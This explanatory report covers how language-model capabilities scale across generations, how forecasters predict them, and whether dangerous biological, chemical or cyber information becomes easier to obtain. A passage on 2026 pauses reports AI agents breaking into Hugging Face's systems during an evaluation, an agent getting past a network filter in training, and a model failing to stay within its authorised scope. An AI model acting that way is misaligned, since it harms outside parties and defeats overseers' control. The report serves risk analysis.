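# How AI capabilities are expected to grow with each model generation, and whether dangerous information will become easier to obtain

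## What dangerous information is and how a better model could change access to it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are computer programs that generate text. Developers replace their models often, and the newer ones tend to answer more questions, make fewer mistakes and operate other software. These improvements are useful to a pharmacist or a chemistry student, but they could also help someone who wants to build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon or break into other people's computers. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, raised this concern with the US Senate in 2023. It is still unclear how much each new model adds to what such a person could already find out, or whether anyone can tell before the model exists. Most of the evidence comes from biology.

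### How developers make a model, and what a generation is

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the right token more likely next time. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts. A model that has learned some chemistry predicts the next word of a chemistry paper better than one that hasn't, so models acquire a great deal of factual knowledge in pre-training without being taught it directly.

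Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant. The developer gives it good answers to imitate and rewards outputs that people prefer. In subjects such as mathematics, where a computer can check the result, the developer also rewards correct outputs. This training by reward is called reinforcement learning. Developers also use post-training to teach the model to refuse certain requests and to produce reasoning models, which write a long series of intermediate steps before answering and so take more computing power per answer. Finally, the developer builds a product around the model, with web search, other tools, and filters that block some requests and replies.

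A generation is a developer's next major model, usually the result of more computing power or better methods than the last. The term is loose and has no standard unit, as OpenAI's numbered models show. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored in the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth. On a semifinal of the USA Biology Olympiad, the score rose from 43 to 87 out of 150. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) attributes GPT-4's exam results mainly to pre-training, because the base model did as well on average as the finished one on multiple-choice exams. OpenAI disclosed neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it), so outsiders could only estimate the resources behind the improvement.

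GPT-5 (August 2025) consists of several models. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document published with the release, describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. It lists GPT-4o as the fast model's predecessor and o3 as the reasoning model's, so comparing "GPT-4" with "GPT-5" skips several releases. GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) places more emphasis on carrying out tasks. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment (getting a model to behave as its developer intends), and describes a model that can fill in forms, install programs and analyse data inside specialised scientific software.

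Model size explains less of the progress than it used to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power during use. A new generation may therefore store more facts, or it may only make better use of facts the old one stored or look up facts that neither stored. There is no reason to expect these changes to affect access to dangerous information equally.

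### What makes information dangerous

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Among the types he distinguished, a data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all that a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to start others working on it. An attention hazard arises when someone points to ideas or data that are already public. Bostrom argued that an adversary must search through countless ways to do harm, and that pointing out the potent ones shortens the search.

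Attention hazard is the category that matters most for language models. Nearly everything a model learns in pre-training comes from text that somebody had already written, so the separate pieces of dangerous information are often already online. A program that sorts the useful pieces from the useless ones may still add to the risk.

Bostrom's definition is much too broad for this report, since it includes the spoiled ending of a film and a rival job applicant's greater knowledge. The dangerous information that AI developers and governments worry about is knowledge or advice that would materially help someone cause serious harm, above all with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber means. Whether information would help materially is hard to judge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out that the materials and techniques of weapons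 work overlap with those of ordinary biological research. Because of this overlap, nobody can draw up a clean list of forbidden sentences. The danger also depends on the reader, since the same paragraph can be old news to a specialist, unusable to a beginner and valuable to a graduate student in a related field.

Language models complicate Bostrom's account in two further ways. First, he considered only true information, while models also produce confident falsehoods (hallucinations). A wrong answer can waste weeks of a would-be attacker's effort, so unreliability is an accidental protection. Developers are working hard to remove that unreliability, for good reasons. Second, he wrote mostly about existing information that then spreads, while a model can compose advice for one person's situation that no document contains.

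### Range and quality

Improvements in a model's range are easy to confuse with improvements in the quality of its answers. Range is the set of questions the model can answer at all, while quality is how accurate and complete its answers are and how well they fit the situation of the person asking.

With GPT-5, quality rose while range hardly changed. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its reasoning model answered 55% correctly without web access, against 54% for o3. But on open-ended requests for longer answers, such as biographies, it made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. The exact ratio is somewhat uncertain because OpenAI used o3 itself, with a web browser, to check the claims. GPT-5's smaller reasoning model got 22% of the SimpleQA questions right, against 24% for its predecessor, o4-mini, but its hallucination rate was 26%, down from 75%, because it was much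 readier to give no answer. Users could therefore get slightly fewer facts from the smaller model than from o4-mini, but could trust them much more.

A school experiment shows what this means in practice. A student mashes spinach leaves, puts a spot of the extract on a strip of paper and lets a solvent creep up it, which separates the pigments into coloured bands. Consider three things the student might ask:

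- Which pigments make the leaf green? Any textbook has this (chlorophyll a and chlorophyll b).
- How much chlorophyll does spinach lose after six months in a freezer? The answer lies scattered over many papers, whose authors used different varieties, temperatures and ways of measuring.
- Why did my strip show a single green smear and no bands? No document has the answer, because it concerns one strip on one afternoon. The spot may have been too heavy, the paper damp or the solvent wrong.

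A better model couldn't improve the answer to the pigment question. Range would help with the freezer question because some of the papers are obscure, though a model with web search may not need to have stored those papers. Quality would help too, because the model has to notice that two of the studies measured different things. The smear question depends almost entirely on quality, since a good adviser asks what the student did and suggests a check that would distinguish a damp strip from a heavy spot. Even good advice is limited by what the student reports, and a student who never noticed that the strip was damp won't mention it.

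Questions about dangerous subjects vary in the same way. A model's score on textbook questions is weak evidence of how well it would answer questions that draw on scattered information or require diagnosing a problem, where a user has the most to gain.

### From the model to the act

For a model's knowledge to end in harm, three things have to hold:

1. The model holds the information or can work it out.
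2. A user can get it out of the model.
3. The user can act on it.

Most announcements about new generations describe what the model can do, which developers usually measure with the safeguards off. Safeguards are measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as refusal training, filters or limits on who may use it. What a model can do without them is its unrestricted capability. Its available capability is what an ordinary user can obtain from the product as the developer offers it, which can be much less. On ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% without its production safeguards, up from 78.5% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the version of Astra that OpenAI released refuses to write even a demonstration attack. In principle, a new generation can have more unrestricted capability than the last one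 and still have less available capability.

How much of a model's capability is available also depends on the user. OpenAI plans to loosen the restrictions for some defenders of computer systems. It has also trained Astra to refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). With an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, the gap between what the model can do and what users can get from it can shrink to almost nothing, because users can remove the safeguards far more easily.

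Besides getting past any safeguards, a user has to know what to ask and recognise a good reply. Google and Anthropic both had experts try to get biological help from Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, models the companies have since replaced. According to *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, such models generally sped up experts' research but confused novices with flattery, thin detail and poor strategic judgement.

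Acting on the answer also requires things that text can't supply, which Chan and colleagues list as the user's expertise, intent, and access to laboratory tools and materials. They conclude from the evidence so far that AI helps mainly with digital tasks and much less with physical ones. This is one reason biology and computer security may develop differently. A model with the right tools can carry out many of the steps of a computer attack itself, while someone still has to do most of the work in a biology laboratory by hand.

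A calculation with invented numbers shows how little it can matter to improve only one step. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model has the right answer, a 20% chance that a given person gets it out of the model and recognises it, and a 2% chance that this person can then act on it successfully. The chance that all three happen is 0.2%, or one in 500. A model that always had the right answer would double that to one in 250, and further gains in its knowledge could not raise it again. A model that knew no more than before but raised the chance of acting successfully from 2% to 20% would multiply the overall chance by ten. In reality the three chances aren't independent. A skilled person is better at both asking and acting, and a model that is good at working out why an experiment failed helps with the laboratory work as well as the written answer.

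Nobody knows how much of the difficulty of carrying out a biological attack comes from a lack of knowledge. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history, too few to show whether knowledge is the obstacle. If it isn't, better models change little. The historical record fits that view, but it also fits the usual reply that few people have so far had both the skill and the motive, and that a model could give the skill to those who have only the motive.

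### Why the comparison is with the internet

The danger a model adds depends on how much it helps a person who already has the web. When a model answers the question about spinach pigments, it adds almost nothing, because the student could have found the same answer with one search. Early sceptics applied this standard when they argued that a chatbot could tell a bad actor nothing that a search engine wouldn't, though their conclusion may be wrong. Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, thinks a model makes a large difference when the information is scattered. He told Transformer that typing one question and getting a synthesis is starkly different from "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

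Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do with a model than a comparison group does without it. In trials, the comparison group can usually search the web but not use a language model. Results so far have been mixed. Uplift can mislead when expressed as a ratio. If 1% of the comparison group succeeds at a task and 4% of the group with a model does, the success rate has quadrupled, but 96% of the people with a model have still failed. It is also harder to keep the comparison group free of AI than it was in 2023, because search engines now put AI-written summaries above their results.

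An expert baseline is the score that human specialists reach on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks for scoring models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving laboratory problems, virologists scored 22.1% within their own areas of expertise, and the leading model scored 43.8%. Chan and colleagues, who cite the result, add that such a score doesn't establish that anyone could carry out an experiment from start to finish. A model can outscore experts on a benchmark and still give a novice no uplift if the novice can't describe the problem or follow the model's suggestions.

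The Virology Capabilities Test was designed to probe tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with explicit knowledge, which is easy to document and pass on. If tacit knowledge really were so hard to write down, a model trained mostly on text should lack it, and Götting's team was shocked at how well one did. Götting tentatively suggests that some of what people call tacit knowledge consists of scattered facts that a model can put together but a human can't without years of experience. That seems plausible for diagnosing a failed experiment, but much less so for manual skills, such as measuring out a tiny volume of liquid without contaminating it, which a novice still has to practise even with excellent advice.

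These distinctions matter because developers have promised stronger safeguards for models that reach certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level for computer security, as Astra has, if it can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and devise ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Tests on the model can largely settle whether it can do this. The company's "High" level for biology is harder to test for, because whether a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm also depends on the novice and on what might go wrong in the laboratory. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could do this when it released the model, but it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

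## How the abilities of the next generation are predicted

Forecasters predict a future model's abilities through a series of estimates, because they can't test it as OpenAI could test GPT-5 before choosing its safeguards. They start with the computing power a developer plans to use and estimate from it how well the model will predict text. They then convert that estimate into benchmark scores, and use the scores to argue what the model could do for a real person. The step from computing power to text prediction is precise enough that developers plan budgets around it. The later steps are less reliable. The last one, from scores to real abilities, is still largely a matter of judgement, and any forecast about dangerous information depends on it.

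### From computing power to training error

During training, developers track a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. The loss for a single token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Developers report the average over many tokens. A model that gave the right token a probability of 50% every time would have a loss of 0.69. No model can reach a loss of 0, which would require perfect prediction, because a sentence that begins "My sister's name is" has many possible endings.

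A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss of a large training run from the results of many smaller ones. The best-known comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At the AI company DeepMind they trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (another word for weights), on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. They fitted this formula to the results:

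L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the model's loss at the end of training.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A/Nᵃ is the extra loss due to the model's limited size. A sets how large this term is, and the exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
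- B/Dᵇ is the extra loss due to the limited amount of text. B and b work in the same way as A and a.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

Training a model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For each token, every parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction, and adjusting the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations. With a fixed compute budget, a bigger model must therefore be trained on less text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with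 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on the same compute budget as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. Developers had been relying on a scaling law that led them to build models too large for their compute budgets.

For Chinchilla, the published constants give a size term of 0.083 and a data term of 0.163, so the predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. If a developer has ten times the compute and splits the increase evenly between parameters and tokens, each grows by the square root of ten, about 3.16, to 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens. The predicted loss falls to about 1.86.

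These constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots on a chart in the original paper. The published formula fitted them badly. The stated margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 caused part of the problem. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that the rest came from a fitting program that stopped too early. The new constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, a = 0.348, B = 2,085 and b = 0.366, and they change the example as follows.

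| Constants | Compute | E | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Chinchilla's | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Ten times as much | 1.69 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Chinchilla's | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Ten times as much | 1.82 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.92 |

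The two fits' estimates of E, the loss that scaling can't remove, differ by more than the gain from ten times the compute. But both fits give similar estimates of how much of the removable loss tenfold compute eliminates, which is about a third (29% with the old constants and 34% with the new). So the formula is a decent guide to what the next increase in compute will do, but a poor one for estimating how much improvement is left in total.

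The work's practical rule, about 20 tokens of text per parameter, has held up. The corrected fit supports it better than the published constants, which implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) found that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that this made no meaningful difference to the rule.

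Fitting a scaling law well takes a lot of care. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted laws to tiny models of 4 to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of training settings they tried at each size. One such setting is the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. With 4 combinations they could see no law, and with 16 they couldn't estimate one reliably. They needed 256 to get an accurate one. They warn that even then, small errors compound when researchers extrapolate the loss to much larger models.

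### Why a small drop in error can matter

When the loss drops from 1.94 to 1.86, the typical probability the model gives to the right token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. Because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, the larger model gives a real passage of 100 tokens a probability about 1,300 times as high as the smaller model does.

The average also hides where the improvement happens. Many tokens are easy, such as the "of" in "as a result of", and a better model has little to gain on them. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 95% of tokens don't improve at all. The whole drop of 0.072 then has to come from the other 5%, whose loss must fall by 1.44 on average. That multiplies the probability of the right token by about four, enough to take it from 10% to 42%. If those tokens are the name of an enzyme or the result of a calculation, the model has gone from usually wrong to nearly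 even odds. (Real improvements are more spread out than this.)

Gopher and Chinchilla show that a small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in exam scores, and that loss alone isn't enough to predict which subjects will improve. With the published constants, the formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, which is 0.06 above Chinchilla's. The corrected constants reduce the gap to 0.03. On a collection of biomedical abstracts, Chinchilla's measured error was about 3% lower than Gopher's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. In college biology, Gopher scored 70.8% and Chinchilla 79.9%. In college mathematics, the score fell from 37% to 32%, which random guessing on four-option questions could produce.

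### From training error to test scores

Loss is still a useful intermediate step. Lourie and colleagues draw on earlier evidence that models trained on the same text have the same abilities at the same loss, even if their sizes and designs differ. But nobody has a dependable way to convert a given loss into a score. Researchers usually fit an S-shaped curve, because scores start near the level of guessing, climb, and flatten out near a ceiling.

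*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) predicts the average score over many tasks from the loss, but leaves the prediction of individual tasks to future work. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines the same data and finds that only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, fluctuated or showed no trend.

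Details of the set-up also mattered. On a test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell as scale increased in one research group's results but followed a smooth curve in another's, though the groups used several of the same training texts. The authors accept that better techniques may eventually make such predictions routine, and both groups used models much smaller than today's leading ones. Still, the results cast doubt on forecasts about dangerous information, because those forecasts concern particular subjects and skills, and a method that accurately predicts the average score over 46 tasks could be badly wrong about virology.

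For tasks where the model has to write out a solution, forecasts may be reliable only over a limited increase in compute. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used smaller models to predict how often the largest one in a family would solve school mathematics problems. Their forecasts from training compute became reliable only once the largest of the smaller models had at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. A tenfold increase falls within that range, but two or three such increases in a row may not. The target had 12 billion parameters, and the factor of a hundred may not hold for larger models.

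The S-shaped curve may be the wrong tool, since no single curve can describe tasks where scores rise, tasks where they level off and tasks where they fall. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a small neural network trained on the records of earlier training runs. The network receives the probabilities a model gives to 256,000 separate tokens, instead of the average loss, together with the model's test scores so far. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, against 3.56 for the S-shaped curve, even though only the curve was given the true future loss. Some tasks remained hard to predict. The network's average error was over five points on a set of yes-or-no questions, compared with about half a point on a sentence completion test.

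However, the network needs data from the first fifth of a training run to predict the rest. Its predictions could help a developer decide, partway through training, whether to prepare stronger safeguards. They are much less useful to a government that wants to know what models will do in two years, because the training runs for those models have not started.

### Predicting from models that already exist

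Most researchers can't afford to train models at many sizes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, showed how to use models that other people had already trained. They collected scores on standard tests for 77 public models from 21 families (a family is a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes). The method has three steps:

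1. Look for a few underlying measures that explain most of the differences in scores. One measure explained nearly 80% of the variation and three explained about 97%. The researchers interpret them as general ability, reasoning and programming.
2. Within each family, relate these measures to training compute. They rise in a straight line with its logarithm, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute.
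3. Fit an S-shaped curve that relates the measures to scores on a harder task.

The method can include models whose training compute is secret, because their test scores can stand in for it. Ruan and colleagues fitted a curve using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. It accurately predicted GPT-4's performance on agent tasks, where a model takes a series of actions, but it needed GPT-4's scores on simpler tests as input. Forecasting an unreleased model also requires a guess about how efficiently its developer will turn compute into ability, which often changes with a new generation.

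Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant measure is largely a stand-in for model size, and that the method counts errors in the tests as differences in ability. His own statistical model, which separates size, ability and measurement error, predicted scores more accurately on tests that weren't used to fit it. This is a reason to distrust labels such as "reasoning" for what the statistics pick out, though it doesn't refute the GPT-4 result.

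In a larger study of the same kind, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) gathered results for about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed after post-training. They then checked whether the boundary formed by these scores in one period still held for models from the next. It held on four of six benchmarks, with an error below two percentage points. On hard mathematics problems, which depend more on working things out than on knowing facts, the boundary kept rising, so the best newer models scored higher with the same pre-training compute.

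They also compared the boundary with models that had only gone through pre-training. These models were close to the boundary on a knowledge-heavy exam but well below it in mathematics and in following instructions. The study relied mainly on open-weight models, so this pattern may not hold for the largest models. If it does, planned compute can be used to predict a good deal about what the next model will know but less about how well it will reason, because reasoning depends more on post-training methods that developers are still inventing.

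### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Forecasts that extend a smooth curve can't predict sudden jumps in ability. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which they found on tasks where models below a certain size did no better than chance but larger ones did well. If dangerous abilities appear this way, developers can't foresee them by testing current models.

Critics replied in 2023 that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the tests. If a problem has ten independent steps and the grader gives credit only when all ten are right, a model that gets each step right half the time solves 0.1% of such problems. At 80% per step it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. The model's accuracy on each step improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. Giving credit for each correct step would show the gradual progress.

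Comparing too few models can produce the same illusion, because a steep curve looks like a jump when there are only three to five model sizes. Ruan and colleagues compared dozens of models and found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve. They could predict the later part of the curve from models with fewer than 7 billion parameters.

Neither explanation accounts for every case. Lourie and colleagues point to later work in which some tasks remained "stubbornly emergent" under other ways of scoring. Vladimír Havlík, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks the argument about scoring misses the point. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), he argues that a network's abilities arise from huge numbers of simple, nonlinear parts working together, and that nobody can derive them from the behaviour of the parts, much as in physics or chemistry.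 He may well be right, but forecasting might still be possible without such a derivation, just as people knew at what temperature water boils long before anyone could explain it in terms of molecules.

Forecasters can often see partial progress before a model fully succeeds at a task, if testers record it. But the critics' argument is less reassuring than it sounds, because the all-or-nothing score is sometimes the one that matters. Someone who follows a ten-step procedure gets nothing from nine correct steps if the tenth ruins the result. The help a model gives could therefore jump from one generation to the next even if its underlying skill rose smoothly.

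### From scores to real abilities

Even an exact prediction of a benchmark score is useful only if the benchmark measures the ability it is meant to measure. Kearns lists the usual problems: a model may have seen the questions during training, answer keys can contain mistakes, and changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift the results. He compares benchmarks with psychological questionnaires. Designers of those questionnaires have to show that a question about anxiety, for example, measures anxiety, but few benchmark designers have done the equivalent.

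No scaling law predicts how a model's abilities will translate into effects on its users. Researchers can estimate those effects more accurately with better tests and trials on people, but so far only for models that already exist.

### How fast the measures are rising

Because the chain is so unreliable, many forecasters skip it and extrapolate what they can measure directly. Training compute is the simplest case. Using data from the research institute Epoch AI up to 2025, Kearns finds that the compute for notable models has grown tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017, or nearly sevenfold a year. Before 2017, a tenfold increase took about five years. If developers used all of the growth for pre-training, they would make the gain in the worked example above about every 14 months. In practice, they now use part of it for reinforcement learning, which the formula doesn't cover.

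The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single number, so researchers can compare models that weren't all tested on the same ones. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 and 150 for GPT-5. It puts growth since April 2024 at about 15 points a year, roughly 90% faster than before. A later Epoch AI analysis, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year. Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 that month.

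Adding 14 or 15 points gives an index of 181 or 182 for the best model in September 2027. That model would be nearly as far ahead of Astra as Astra is ahead of GPT-5. Even if the trend holds on average, individual models will score above or below it. The best score rose by less than 12 points a year between OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra.

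More importantly, a number like 182 doesn't show which abilities account for the 15-point rise. Better mathematics and programming could produce all of it while advice on laboratory work barely improved. Advice on laboratory work could also improve while mathematics and programming barely changed, even if the index rose much less. The index also doesn't measure available capability.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a more intuitive unit, the length of task that a model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the tasks, mostly in software, take skilled people. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this 50% time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The time horizon was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least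 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the test can't show whether progress has since sped up or slowed down.

Estimates of the pace vary widely. In METR's table of January 2026, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but only about every 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using METR's stricter measure of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. From 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would grow in a year to about 58 hours (a week and a half of full-time work) if it doubled every 196 days, 128 hours if it doubled every four months, and 275 hours (nearly seven weeks) if it doubled every 89 days. A 50% success rate on software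 tasks is also weak evidence of ability in biology, where a failed attempt can waste weeks and a computer usually can't check the result.

### What could slow the trend

Text might run short because, according to the formula, a developer needs about three times as much of it to get the full benefit of ten times the compute. If Chinchilla's developers had used ten times the compute to train a larger model on the same text, the published constants give a loss of 1.89, compared with 1.86 if they had also had enough new text. Even an infinitely large model trained on the same text would only reach 1.85. Reusing text helps somewhat (Chinchilla went through Wikipedia more than three times), but Hoffmann and colleagues vouch for their results only when a model sees its data once. Reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming avoids the shortage because a computer can check any number of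 new attempts. Laboratory biology can't be checked as easily, so a shortage of text could slow progress there more than the general indices would show.

Electricity and money also limit how fast training runs can grow. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the largest site in operation, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A training run ten times larger than one using the whole site would need ten such sites if the chips and the number of weeks stayed the same. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about 725 billion dollars in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Compute for the largest models has been growing much faster, by nearly sevenfold a year. Better chips, longer runs and a larger share of each company's chips for a single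 model have to make up the difference, and the last two can't keep increasing indefinitely. Lourie and colleagues note that experiments, rather than the final training run, account for most of the cost of developing a model.

Safety concerns also slowed development in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training, and the company announced a wider pause covering training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. It set no end date and said it would resume training only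 once confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal.

At 15 index points a year, a two-week pause reduces the expected gain by about 0.6 points, far too little to notice. A three-month pause would reduce it by nearly 4 points if every leading developer stopped, and by less if only one did, because the trend follows the best model from any company. The pauses also mainly affected reinforcement learning and tool use, the source of much recent progress, so their length alone may understate their effect. GPT-6.1 Astra already exists, but shelving it keeps it from users and out of public rankings, and an outsider who follows the index could mistake its absence for a slowdown in what developers can build.

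## How larger models come to hold more specialised facts

Training error and capability indices average over everything a model does, but the range of questions it can answer from memory depends on the facts stored in its parameters. Larger models store more facts, and most of the extra ones are rarer than those a small model already has. This makes it possible to predict roughly which published facts a larger model will learn. However large it is, a model cannot recall a fact that never appeared in its training text.

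### How repetition stores a fact

When a model trains on the sentence "The poet Dante was born in Florence", its weights are adjusted to make it slightly more likely to predict "Florence" as the last word. One adjustment has almost no lasting effect, because training on millions of other sentences then changes the same weights in other ways. But many documents mention Dante's birthplace in different wordings, and the adjustments they have in common add up. If a minor poet's birthplace appears on only three web pages, the model receives few such adjustments, and training on later text can largely undo them.

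*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) describes how models recall facts in terms of signal and noise. A network has to store more facts than it has separate directions, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, while extra parameters reduce the interference from other facts. Interference falls roughly with the square root of the number of directions, so a network with four times as many directions has about half the interference. The model can recall a fact when its signal is stronger than the interference. The team calls this a motivated guess at the mechanism. It fits their data, but other explanations would too.

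If this is right, small models should recall only the most repeated facts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on simple completions such as "The capital of X is". Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters already got 85% or more of the capitals and official languages right. Across all six kinds of fact tested, including which sport a person plays, the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3 models rose from 28% at 0.6 billion parameters to 64% at 14 billion.

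### Counting the documents behind an answer

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) provides the classic evidence that how often a fact appears in training text matters. The researchers ran a program over 2.1 terabytes of training text to identify the people, places and things in every document. For each quiz question, they then counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents, and over 55% when there were about 10,000. Accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents.

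The document counts are crude. In a sample of 300, only a third of the documents counted as relevant contained enough information to answer the question. Questions about rare facts might also be harder in themselves, but people given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on those questions.

To test for cause and effect, the team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. These documents made up about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the original text. Both models did badly on questions that had few.

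Larger models answered questions about rare facts more accurately, but the improvement was slow. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the parameter count. Kandpal's team extended that line and estimated that a model would need 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM. (Their introduction gives 10¹⁵ for "competitive" accuracy.) Both numbers are very rough, since they are extrapolated from models with 0.56 to 176 billion parameters. Collecting more web text doesn't look like an easy solution either, because the team compared five large text collections and found that facts rare in one were usually rare in the others.

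### How much a model can hold

To measure how much a model can store, researchers need to know exactly how much information its training text contains. For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) therefore generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people, with randomly chosen details such as birth date, university and employer. Each birth date was one of 67,200 possibilities, which takes about 16 bits to specify (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question). Models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, so one birth date took up the equivalent of eight parameters. Capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared only 100 times.

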